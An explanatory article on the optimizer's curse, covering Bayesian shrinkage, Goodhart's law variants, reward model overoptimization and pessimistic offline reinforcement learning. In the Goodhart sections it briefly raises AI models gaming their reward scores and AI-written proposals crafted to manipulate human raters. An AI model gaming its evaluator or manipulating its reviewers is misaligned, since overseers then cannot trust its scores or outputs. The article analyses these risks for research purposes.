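# Shrinkage and pessimism as corrections for choosing the option with the best estimate

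## Why the best-looking option disappoints

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. It affects anyone who estimates the value of several options with some error and picks the highest, such as a company ranking investments, a charity evaluator ranking programs or software ranking its own candidate answers. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the problem and showed that it occurs even when no individual estimate is biased, because picking the highest estimate tends to select overestimates. Statistics, reinforcement learning and AI safety each have their own corrections, most of which either discount the top option's estimate or keep the choice close to something already trusted.

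### An upward bias from unbiased estimates

A couple choosing among three restaurants for Saturday dinner picks the one with the best average review. Each restaurant has a true value, which here is the average enjoyment they would get from it over many visits. They cannot observe the true value, so they use the review average as an estimate. Because the estimate stands in for the true value, it is also a proxy. In Smith and Winkler's business version, the true value is what a firm would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, and the estimate is the result of a $50,000 consulting study.

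Suppose all three restaurants deserve 4.0 stars and the reviewers are honest. Each restaurant has only a handful of reviews, some written after an unusually good or bad evening, so the averages might come out at 3.7, 4.0 and 4.4. The couple goes to the third restaurant expecting 4.4 and gets 4.0. Next month a different restaurant may have the inflated average, and they will choose that one instead. If they had picked a restaurant before looking at the averages, its average would have been as likely to be too low as too high. Because they picked the restaurant with the highest average, that average is more likely to be too high.

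The general proof is three lines long. An estimate V of a true value μ is unbiased if, over many repetitions, it averages out to μ. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the chain:

V(winner) − μ(winner) ≥ V(winner) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The first step holds because the best option is worth at least as much as the winner. The second holds because the winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate. The right-hand side averages to zero over the errors because the best option's estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side, which is the gap between what the chooser expects and gets, must therefore average at least zero. Its average is positive if the errors sometimes make another option's estimate higher than the best option's. The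 argument doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

In Smith and Winkler's first example, which Ben-Haim reprints, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is negative only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. It averages 0.85, so a chooser who takes it at face value should expect the option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations. This expected shortfall grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. It is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four, and 1.54 for ten. For thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

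The bias is smaller when the estimates share errors. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser picks an option whose estimate is too high. If the errors always move together, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time and the bias disappears. Estimates for several ways to develop one oil field, which all depend on the same guess about how much oil is there, fall between these two cases.

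### Two harms, and a misprint that separates them

The forecast is furthest off when the options have equal true values, since better information could not have told them apart. Smith and Winkler therefore also spread the three true values out to −Δ, 0 and +Δ, keeping the errors the same. The disappointment figures they published for this case in 2006 are wrong because of an error in their simulation. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures, which are much larger. The old ones still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

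| Separation Δ | Average disappointment, corrected | Figure printed in 2006 | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

The wrong column seems to measure disappointment against the value of the best option instead of the value of the option chosen. At a separation of 1.0, direct calculation puts the average winning estimate at about 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best option's value of 1.0. But the chooser does not always pick the best option, and the chosen option is worth only about 0.68 on average. Subtracting 0.68 from 1.22 gives the corrected disappointment of 0.54.

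The difference between the two columns, 0.32, is the value lost by sometimes choosing a worse option, which decision theorists call regret. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) express this as an identity for experiments that compare several treatments: the overshoot relative to the chosen treatment, minus the overshoot relative to the best one, equals regret. The optimizer's curse can therefore go along with two harms, an inflated forecast and a worse choice, which need not rise and fall together. With three identical options, the forecast is most inflated but regret is zero. In Smith and Winkler's numbers, regret peaks at a separation of around 0.8, where the options differ enough for the choice to matter but are still hard to tell apart reliably.

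A correction can remove the forecast's bias without reducing regret. Subtracting 0.85 from each of the three estimates in the first example makes the forecast right on average but does not change the ranking. Berman and colleagues make the same point about bootstrap corrections, which resample the data to estimate the bias and then subtract it. The chooser still picks the same treatment, so regret does not change.

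Some corrections make the choice worse. Sample splitting uses half the data to pick the winner and the other half to estimate its value, which removes the bias from the estimate but bases the choice on less evidence. If two treatments truly differ by a fifth of a standard deviation and each is tested on 50 people, the formula from Berman and colleagues gives about a 16% chance of picking the inferior one using all the data, and about 24% using half. Whether the extra errors are acceptable depends on whether the decision-maker needs a good forecast or a good choice.

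In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman says the optimizer is not making bad decisions, only expecting too much from them, which is fair when all the estimates are about equally reliable. When they are not, the optimizer can also choose the wrong option. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who chooses by the label takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

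When errors are unequal, the options the evaluator knows least about fill the top of the ranking. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a charity evaluator comparing 15 well-evidenced programs with 15 speculative ones. Both groups had the same spread of true effects, but the speculative estimates had errors four times as large. A speculative program ranked first 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong pick. Funding the best-looking well-evidenced program instead saved nearly twice as many lives. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goodness estimate biaser*, raises the same worry about an AI system choosing among plans. To correct for this, the deduction has to be larger for noisier estimates, as it is in shrinkage toward a prior. Deducting the same amount from every estimate doesn't help.

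### When the error is more than noise

So far we have assumed that each estimate is right on average and is off only by chance. But estimates often come from a model fitted to past data, and the model's errors can be systematic. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked at 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and found that all but two had used a fitted model to judge what the new policy would achieve. To test this standard method, they simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%.

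A model can be accurate on cases that are common in the historical data and badly wrong on rare ones, either because its form is too simple or because the fitting procedure pulls its predictions toward zero where data are thin. An optimized policy shifts people toward the cases where such errors look like gains. Sample splitting does not fix this, because a second model trained on fresh data from the same source tends to make the same errors on the same cases, and so produces the same false gains.

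This is a different failure from bad luck with reviewers, and there is a standard vocabulary for the difference. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds roughly that a statistical regularity breaks down once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort such breakdowns into four kinds:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.
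- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the chooser intervenes in a way that raises the proxy, or breaks its link with the goal, without raising the goal to match.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the fact that the chooser relies on the proxy.

Smith and Winkler's version of the optimizer's curse is the regressional kind, and the refugee simulation is closer to the extremal kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal kind. If informative answers happen to be long, a reward model (a model trained to score another model's outputs) may learn to score length, and choosing answers by its scores then gives longer ones that are no better. The paper's experiments did not cover the adversarial kind because the models were too weak to manipulate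 their scores deliberately.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, by using Bayes' rule. It calls extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because the behavior changes sharply as optimization gets stronger. Whether regressional Goodhart is the easiest depends on the shape of the noise.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes choosing by a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normal, high scorers fall short of their scores but remain good choices. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so past some point a higher score predicts a worse option.

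### Measuring distance from a reference

If the danger lies in moving toward options that the data barely cover, it helps to measure how far the choices move. Before they began reading reviews, the couple might have gone to restaurant A on 50% of Saturdays, to B on 40% and to C on 10%. Those habits are their reference distribution, the trusted pattern of choices from which any change starts. For a language model, the reference distribution is usually the model before further training. After reading reviews that favor C, the couple switches to 10% A, 10% B and 80% C.

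The density ratio of an option is its new probability divided by its reference probability. The ratio is 0.2 for A, 0.25 for B and 8 for C. It is the factor by which the switch multiplies the effect of an error in that option's rating. If C's rating is two stars too high and the others are exact, the average error per Saturday rises from 0.2 stars under the old habits, which the couple might never notice, to 1.6 stars under the new ones, eight times as much.

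Coverage describes how well the reference represents the options that a good policy would choose. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it as the density ratio averaged under the good policy, so a high number means poor coverage. If the new habits are the good ones, the average is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 8, or about 6.4.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averages the *logarithm* of the density ratio under the new distribution. Here it is 0.1 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.25 + 0.8 × ln 8, about 1.36. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Because of the logarithm, it grows slowly as departures get large. If the couple had originally gone to C on 1% of Saturdays and to B on 49%, the average density ratio would be ten times as high, about 64, but the KL divergence would rise only to about 3.2.

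There are two kinds of correction for the curse. One changes the estimate, by shrinking it toward a prior or replacing it with a low but plausible value, and then picks the top scorer as before. The other keeps the estimate but limits how far the choice may move from a reference. Bastani and colleagues mention examples of both in their own field. Some methods maximize a conservative lower bound on the improvement, and others penalize the shift away from the historical policy, for instance by its KL divergence. The couple could lower C's rating because so few people have reviewed it, or they could believe the rating but still go there only every other Saturday.

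## Shrinking estimates toward a prior

How far the couple should lower restaurant C's rating depends on how much the true values of restaurants in their town differ and how far off an average of so few reviews tends to be. Suppose the true values average 3.8 stars with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the error in an average of a few reviews has a standard deviation of 0.4. Restaurants worth 4.4 stars are then rare and lucky reviews are common, so a restaurant rated 4.4 is more likely to be a fairly good one with lucky reviews than a superb one.

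The couple's belief about restaurants before they look at any ratings is their prior. Write m for its mean, τ² for its variance and σ² for the variance of the error in an estimate V, and assume that true values and errors are both normal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value μ after seeing V, called the posterior, is proportional to

exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²)

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is normal too, and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives the shrinkage formula:

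posterior mean = m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between options. For restaurant C, it is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.36. The restaurant's rating is 0.6 stars above the town's average. Multiplying that gap by w reduces it to 0.22 stars, which lowers the forecast from 4.4 to about 4.0. With ten times as many reviews, w would be 0.85 and the forecast 4.3. Smith and Winkler recommended this kind of adjustment.

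### Why the winner needs no second discount

If the prior is right, the top option's posterior mean needs no further deduction for having come out on top. The estimates determine which option is chosen, and given those estimates, the expected true value of that option equals its posterior mean. Since this holds for every set of estimates, it also holds on average across all of them.

For example, suppose three options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate has an error drawn from the same distribution. The highest estimate averages 1.20, while the true value of that option averages 0.60. Here w is one half, so the shrunken forecast also averages 0.60, and the expected disappointment is zero.

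The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that Bayesian conclusions need no adjustment for selection, because they already condition on the data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof for online experiments at Meta, where a team launches a product change only if its measured effect passes a threshold. The posterior is the prior times the likelihood of the result, divided by the overall probability of the result. Looking only at launched changes divides both the top and bottom of this fraction by the overall chance of passing, which cancels, so the posterior stays the same.

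The cancellation requires a new true effect for each experiment. Mudd and colleagues contrast this with a team that tests a single change to a recommender system many times and estimates its effect only from the runs that passed. The chance of passing then depends on the one effect the team wants to estimate, so it does not cancel. Suppose the change does nothing, each run has a standard error of 1, and only results above 1.64 count. Those results average 2.06, and shrinking each by half still leaves an average of 1.03. Statisticians after Dawid, among them Daniel Yekutieli in 2012, worked out in which situations the chance of passing cancels.

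The posterior also has to account for everything that influenced the choice. In a fuller version of the Meta paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) simulated changes that had to pass on two metrics, such as clicks and revenue, while the analyst shrank the revenue estimate alone. When the true effects on the two metrics were strongly correlated, ordinary shrinkage pulled the revenue estimates down too far, because the analyst had left out the fact that the change passed on clicks, which was also evidence of a good effect on revenue. A wrong prior also reintroduces bias.

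### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, w is the same for every option, so shrinkage lowers the winner's forecast but, like a flat deduction, doesn't change the ranking. Gu and Koenker (2023) prove in *Invidious Comparisons*, a study of methods for ranking things like hospitals and schools, that two other Bayesian criteria also give this ranking when the errors have equal variance. They also show that, even with a perfect prior, slightly more than half of the options selected as the top 10% do not belong there if the errors vary as much as the true values. The proportion is still about 30% when the true values have five times the variance of the errors.

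When some estimates are more reliable than others, shrinkage can reverse their ranking. Suppose a company is choosing between two projects. Projects of this type earn $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $5 million. The company has studied project A closely and has only a rough guess for project B.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate ($ million) | 16 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 2.5 | 10 |
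| Weight w | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Posterior mean ($ million) | 14.8 | 12.0 |

B has the higher estimate, but A is the better choice. B's estimate would have to reach $34 million to draw level.

Shrinkage raises estimates that fall below the prior mean, so it can favor the more uncertain option. If both estimates had been $4 million, the formula would have raised A to $5.2 million and B to $8.8 million, and the company should then prefer B, the project it knows less about. A project that nobody has studied gets the prior mean of $10 million. Pessimism would penalize that project for its uncertainty, because it ranks options by a low but plausible value.

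Ranking by posterior mean is right for someone who wants the most value on average. When some estimates are more reliable than others, the best ranking can be different for someone with another goal. In the example, project A has about a 1% chance of being worth more than $20 million and project B has almost a 4% chance, so a venture fund that only cares about huge successes should take B. Gu and Koenker give an example in which 5% of options have a true value of 5 and the rest have values of 0.5 or −1. With the same limits on the number of picks and the share of false picks, ranking by the probability of a positive true value found 39% of the top 5%, while ranking by the probability of being in the top 5% found 69%.

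### When a higher score is worse news

The company knew how reliable each of its estimates was, but sometimes that information is missing. A restaurant app, for example, might show average ratings but hide the number of reviews. A perfect 5.0 is far more likely with two reviews than with two hundred. A 5.0 is therefore evidence that a restaurant has few reviews, and one rated 4.7 may be the safer choice.

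Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, generalized this to success. In their main model, people succeed or fail over many rounds, and each success raises the chance of another, more strongly for some people than for others. A nearly unbroken run of successes then mostly indicates strong momentum after early luck, so people with good but less extreme records have higher expected skill.

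For example, suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for nine estimates in ten and 5 for the tenth, and the chooser cannot tell which is which. Then w is 0.8 for a reliable estimate and about 0.04 for an unreliable one. The posterior mean averages the results of using each w, weighted by how likely it is that each kind of estimate produced the observed score.

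| Score | Chance that the estimate is unreliable | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.45 |
| 2.5 | 21% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.20 |

Expected value peaks at a score of about 2.5 and then falls sharply, because reliable estimates almost never reach 4. A chooser who knows this should take an option that scores 2.5 over one that scores 5. The fixed-weight formula can't produce this ranking because its forecast rises linearly with the score.

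The same thing can happen over repeated rounds of selection. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens) models agents whose performance in each period is skill plus noise, with skill unrelated to risk-taking. The average skill of the surviving agents can rise at first and later fall. Noise can also be deliberate. *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) studies an employer who decides whether to keep an agent after seeing a noisy signal of quality, when the agent can alter the amount of noise. In equilibrium, the employer keeps the agent only if the signal is neither very bad nor very good.

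### Why the tails decide

How far this goes depends on how often extreme errors occur compared with extreme true values. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) analyze an estimate that is the sum of a true value and an independent error, and examine how the average true value changes as the chooser requires higher estimates.

Suppose an estimate is 10 units above average. The true value and the error may have contributed 5 each, or one of them may have contributed all 10. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a deviation lowers the log-probability by half its square. Two deviations of 5 lower it by 25 in total and a single deviation of 10 lowers it by 50, so an even split is far more likely, and a high estimate still indicates a high true value. Now suppose the tails are heavier, and a deviation lowers the log-probability only by its square root. Two deviations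 of 5 then lower it by about 4.5 and a single deviation of 10 by about 3.2. The most likely explanation is now that one component contributed nearly all 10 units, and this was probably the error if the error has the heavier tail.

Thomas and Kwa prove that if the error has a sufficiently heavy tail, and the tail of the true value is lighter by a wide enough margin, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises. In this case, which they call catastrophic Goodhart, extreme selection does no better than picking at random. If the error's upper tail is lighter than exponential, as it is when the error is normally distributed, raising the threshold keeps increasing the average true value, without limit if the true value has no upper bound.

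The table above belongs to the lighter-tailed case, since a mix of two normal errors still has a normal tail. Its expected value eventually rises again, but so slowly that only a score of about 42 would match the peak of 1.60. *AISC team report* (2023), from a group at the research program AI Safety Camp, gave each action a normal error but drew its standard deviation at random from an exponential distribution, so a few actions had enormous errors. The expected true value rose with the proxy for a while, then fell back to the prior mean without recovering, whether the true values were normal or spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5.

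The team also tried errors that clustered around −1, 0 and 1, as might happen if the errors had several causes. The expected true value then rose and fell more than once along the scale, a pattern they call "Goodhart's rollercoaster". In all these models the posterior mean remains a correct forecast, and an agent that maximizes it avoids the bad region without further correction. But the agent needs to know the distribution of the errors, including the parts it has rarely seen.

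Thomas and Kwa were considering a process in which people rate AI-written proposals for alignment research and keep the best. They concede that errors there would not be independent of quality. An ambitious plan may have a wider range of possible consequences and also be harder to judge, while a formal proof is easy to check however good it is. When errors depend on quality, selecting on the estimate can do worse on average than choosing at random even if the evaluator is unbiased, which cannot happen when they are independent. A review posted under their article adds that a proposal written to manipulate its reader would break the link between rating and quality altogether, and that this would not resemble random noise.

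### Getting the prior from the options themselves

A couple choosing among three restaurants has too few estimates to derive a prior from them, so it needs another source. A company with hundreds of past experiments can estimate a prior from their results, a method called empirical Bayes. In the normal case, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors, so subtracting the error variance gives the variance of the true values. If the estimates have a variance of 5 and the known error variance is 4, the true values have a variance of about 1, and the weight w on each estimate is about 1/5, or 0.2.

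The idea goes back to the statistician Herbert Robbins in the 1950s. In his example, as Gu and Koenker retell it, each of many hidden numbers is either +1 or −1, and the statistician measures each one with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Taken alone, a positive measurement suggests +1 and a negative one suggests −1. But the whole set of measurements shows roughly how common each value is, which can change the best guess about a particular number even though the other measurements have nothing to do with it. If 90% of the numbers are +1, the best cutoff moves from 0 to about −1.1, so a measurement of −0.5 should count as a +1.

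Empirical Bayes doesn't have to assume that the true values are normally distributed. If an estimate V has normal error with known variance σ², Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean of the true value as V + σ²f′(V)/f(V), where f is the density of all the estimates. The correction is largest where f changes fastest relative to its height, and it can be computed from the estimates and σ² alone.

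The Meta method, Bayesian hybrid shrinkage, addresses a weakness of using one normal prior for every experiment: if most product changes do almost nothing and a few have large effects, a single prior variance fitted to all of them shrinks the few real successes too much. Mudd and colleagues therefore give each experiment its own prior variance, which grows with the size of its result. In the version they use, the prior mean is zero and the prior variance is (V² + τ²)/4, where V is the experiment's estimate and τ² is the variance fitted to past experiments. If τ² and the error variance both equal 1, an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.33, compared with 0.5 under ordinary shrinkage, and an estimate of 5 shrinks to 4.3, compared with 2.5. The correction approaches zero for very large estimates.

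They tested this on 167 experiments that Meta had run a second time with new participants, using the second result as a stand-in for the true effect. Multiplied by 1,000, the average absolute error was 1.280 for the unadjusted estimates, 1.121 with ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 with the hybrid, 21% below the unadjusted figure. Noise in the repeat runs adds to all three figures, so the relative improvement looks smaller than it was. According to the 2025 version, the nominal 90% uncertainty intervals contained the repeat result 92% of the time without adjustment and 91% with either kind of shrinkage.

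In their simulations, ordinary shrinkage did best when its prior was correct. When the true effects had very heavy tails, it did worse than no correction, and the hybrid beat both.

The hybrid method shrinks extreme results least, while Denrell and Liu argue that these results deserve the least trust. Both conclusions follow from Bayes' rule, under different assumptions about the tails of the effect and error distributions. A large randomized experiment averages over many people, so its chance error is close to normal with a known size. Under those assumptions, a result ten standard errors from zero is very unlikely to arise by chance, which leaves a big effect as the only explanation. But if a logging bug can also produce such a result, the error has a heavy tail too, and the hybrid method would barely shrink the bug's effect.

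### Shrinkage inside a fitted model

Many decision-makers fit a model to past data with regularization, a penalty on large coefficients that keeps the model from fitting noise, and then choose the option it predicts will work best, without shrinking the options' estimates directly. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the coefficients, is a form of shrinkage because its coefficients are the posterior means under a normal prior centered on zero. But Bastani and colleagues found large false gains from regularized models in their refugee simulation, and a simple example in the same paper shows how these gains can arise.

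In a simple example, refugees can go to city A or city B, and their chances of employment depend only on language skill x, measured from the average, with coefficient b. The city makes no difference, so all assignments are equally good. The model has one coefficient for skill and another for skill in city B. Because nearly all past refugees went to B, these two variables are almost identical in the historical data, and ridge regression splits the effect evenly between them, giving each a coefficient of b/2.

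For city B, the halves add up to b, so the predictions are correct. For city A, only the general half applies, so the model predicts bx/2 where the truth is bx. Refugees with below-average skill have negative x, so the model's prediction for them in A is too high. An optimizer using this model sends all of them to A and forecasts an average gain of about 0.2b per refugee, but the real gain is zero. Bastani and colleagues prove that, in a version of this example where A becomes rarer as the data grow, the measured prediction error can shrink toward zero while the false gain remains.

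This doesn't contradict the posterior mean's immunity. The ridge prior makes a general effect of skill and an effect only in city B equally plausible. The forecast would be right on average over many situations, some of each kind. In the example the effect is always general, so the prior is wrong in the same direction every time. Low-skilled refugees in city A would have done badly, but the data included very few of them, so shrinkage moved the prediction for them up toward the middle.

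Bastani and colleagues prefer to check a new policy with inverse probability weighting. This method uses only the refugees whose actual city matches the one the new policy would have picked, and it gives more weight to those whose assignment was less likely. It needs no model of how refugees would have fared in other cities. But with 43 cities, few refugees match, and in the simulation the results were too noisy to show whether a policy worked. The simulation also does not show that real refugee-matching algorithms fail. Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the two teams behind the best-known algorithms before publishing it. One team, led by Kirk Bansak, responded with new estimates of its algorithm's gains that did not rely on a predictive model.

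## Lower bounds in offline reinforcement learning

A program that matches refugees to cities makes one decision per person. Other problems, such as adjusting a patient's treatment day by day or steering a robot arm, need a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Reinforcement learning trains programs for such problems by trial and error. The program's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state, and the goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole series. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or the logs of a human-controlled robot, and cannot experiment. It tries to improve on the policy that produced the data.

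### How overestimates build up

Most methods estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it. This is the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. The learner does not know the true values in the next state, so it uses the highest of its estimates. The optimizer's curse inflates each maximum, and the inflated value feeds into the estimates one step earlier, where the learner takes another maximum.

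Suppose a task has ten steps. Each step offers three actions that all have zero reward and lead to the same next state, and the reward estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. At the last step, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, as in Smith and Winkler's example with three options. Each earlier step adds another 0.85, so the estimated value of the whole task averages 8.5, although its true value is zero.

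An offline learner can't try the actions it overrates, so it never gets the disappointing rewards that would lead it to lower its estimates. In a simulation from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a learner repeated the update 200 times on a fixed dataset without any correction, and its final policy earned 24.7% of the best possible reward.

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of value estimates based on different experience. The learner chooses an action with one set and evaluates it with the other. An error that makes an action look best in one set is unlikely to recur in the other, so in the ten-step example the expected total falls from 8.5 to zero. Many offline methods still train two or more value estimators, known as critics. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two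 strong methods performed worse on a maze task and a manipulation task without their second critic.

This removes only errors that the two sets of estimates do not share. As with sample splitting in the refugee simulation, both critics can make the same mistake about an action that the dataset barely covers.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Pessimism lowers the estimated values of actions that the dataset covers poorly. The simplest setting is a bandit problem, in which the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward. Suppose the reward is always 1 or 0. The dataset contains 1,000 tries of an arm that gives 1 with probability 0.6, and two tries each of 100 other arms that give 1 with probability 0.5.

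About a quarter of those 100 arms will have paid out on both tries, for a perfect average. A learner that picks the highest average will choose one of these lucky arms, whose estimated payout is 1.0 but whose true average payout is 0.5. The typical error of an average is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of tries, so a more careful learner can subtract 1/√n from each average. This gives a lower confidence bound, which is an estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty.

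| | Well-tested arm | Lucky arm |
|---|---|---|
| Tries | 1,000 | 2 |
| Average payout | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Penalty 1/√n | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Lower confidence bound | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Shrinkage would also find the right arm if the learner estimated its prior from the arms. But if the learner used a prior that treats every payout rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it would estimate the lucky arms' rates at 0.75 and still choose one of those arms. The lower bound doesn't require a prior, only a margin that the errors rarely exceed.

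Write b for an arm's margin and L for its lower bound, the average minus b. If the margins cover the errors of all the arms at once, then

μ(best) − μ(chosen) ≤ μ(best) − L(chosen) ≤ μ(best) − L(best) ≤ 2b(best)

The first step holds because no arm is worth less than its lower bound, and the second because the chosen arm has the highest lower bound. The third holds because the best arm's average is at most b below its true value and the learner subtracts another b, so the arm's lower bound is at most 2b below its true value. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes this inequality as folklore.

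The loss therefore depends only on how well the dataset covers the best arm. In the example, the margins hold about 96% of the time, and when they do, the loss is at most 2/√1000, or 0.063. Every other arm is worse by 0.1, so in those cases the learner must have picked the best one.

### Pessimism at every step

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this argument to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, needs a penalty Γ for each state and action at each step. The penalties must be large enough to cover all the one-step estimation errors with high probability. The algorithm then works backward from the last step:

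1. Estimate each action's value from the data, as the immediate reward plus the value already computed for the next state.
2. Subtract the penalty Γ, and limit the result to the range of totals that are possible from this step on.
3. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, record that result as the value of the state, and move back one step.

The recorded values already include penalties, so uncertainty about later steps carries over to earlier ones. An action that leads into poorly covered states gets a low value even if that action is common in the data.

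With high probability, the learned policy falls short of the optimal policy by at most

2 × E[Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_H]

where H is the number of steps and the average runs over the states and actions that the *optimal* policy would visit. Data about other paths does not enter the bound. Jin and colleagues trace the loss of a learner without penalties to two main sources. One is that the policy and its estimation errors come from the same data, which they call spurious correlation and which is the optimizer's curse in another setting. The penalty eliminates this part, because with high probability no estimate now exceeds the truth. The other source is missing information about the optimal path.

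They also derive a penalty of c√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) for tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear in a list of features φ. Λ adds up the features of all the examples in the dataset, so the penalty is small for actions that resemble many recorded ones. In a bandit, it becomes c/√(n + 1), almost the penalty in the example. They prove that no algorithm can have a much better worst-case guarantee on these linear tasks, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

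### How much coverage is enough

Many earlier guarantees required the dataset to cover every possible policy. In the bandit example, each rarely tried arm accounts for 2 of the 1,200 tries, so a policy that always chose such an arm would have a density ratio of 600.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, consider only how well the dataset covers the optimal policy. Their measure C*, often called single-policy concentrability, is the highest ratio of the optimal policy's density to the dataset's. They prove that, up to constants and logarithms, the lower-bound rule loses at most √(C*/N) in a bandit problem with N samples. In the example, the best arm accounts for 1,000 of the 1,200 tries, so C* is 1.2 and the bound is about 0.03. With 600 in place of 1.2, the formula would give about 0.7, a weak bound for rewards between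 0 and 1.

When C* is 1, the data come from the optimal policy and the learner can copy it. Copying still works well in a bandit problem as long as C* is below 2, because the best arm then makes up more than half of the data. The learner can pick the most-tried arm without looking at the rewards, and its chance of being wrong falls exponentially as the dataset grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the lower-bound rule cannot match this and also be optimal at higher values of C* unless the learner knows which range C* is in. In the example, C* is in the range where copying does better.

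When the learner has to choose in several different contexts, however, such as for patients with different conditions, the lower-bound rule is optimal up to logarithmic factors over the whole range of C*. Its loss shrinks like 1/N when the data are nearly expert and like 1/√N otherwise. For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the rule is nearly optimal for part of the range and conjecture that it is for the rest.

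Penalizing each step separately can be too cautious, because the worst cases at different steps may be impossible together. Suppose we know from records that a delivery route with two legs takes 60 minutes, and that each leg takes between 20 and 40. Assuming the worst for each leg gives a total of 80 minutes, which cannot happen.

Xie and colleagues responded to this problem in 2021 with Bellman-consistent pessimism, named after the equation that links an action's value to the value of the next state. Their method considers many value functions, each a complete set of action values, and keeps those that roughly satisfy this equation throughout the data. It scores each policy by the lowest starting value that any of these functions gives it, then picks the policy with the highest score. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes this family of methods as maximizing a value function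 "chosen pessimistically from a confidence set". For the delivery route, every value function that fits the records gives a total of 60 minutes. The computation is much harder, since the learner has to search a whole set of value functions instead of subtracting a number.

### A bonus for explorers, a penalty for everyone else

Agents that can experiment usually add the uncertainty to their estimates as an exploration bonus. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts the same term as a penalty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the bonus leads the agent to collect data in uncertain regions, which an offline learner cannot do.

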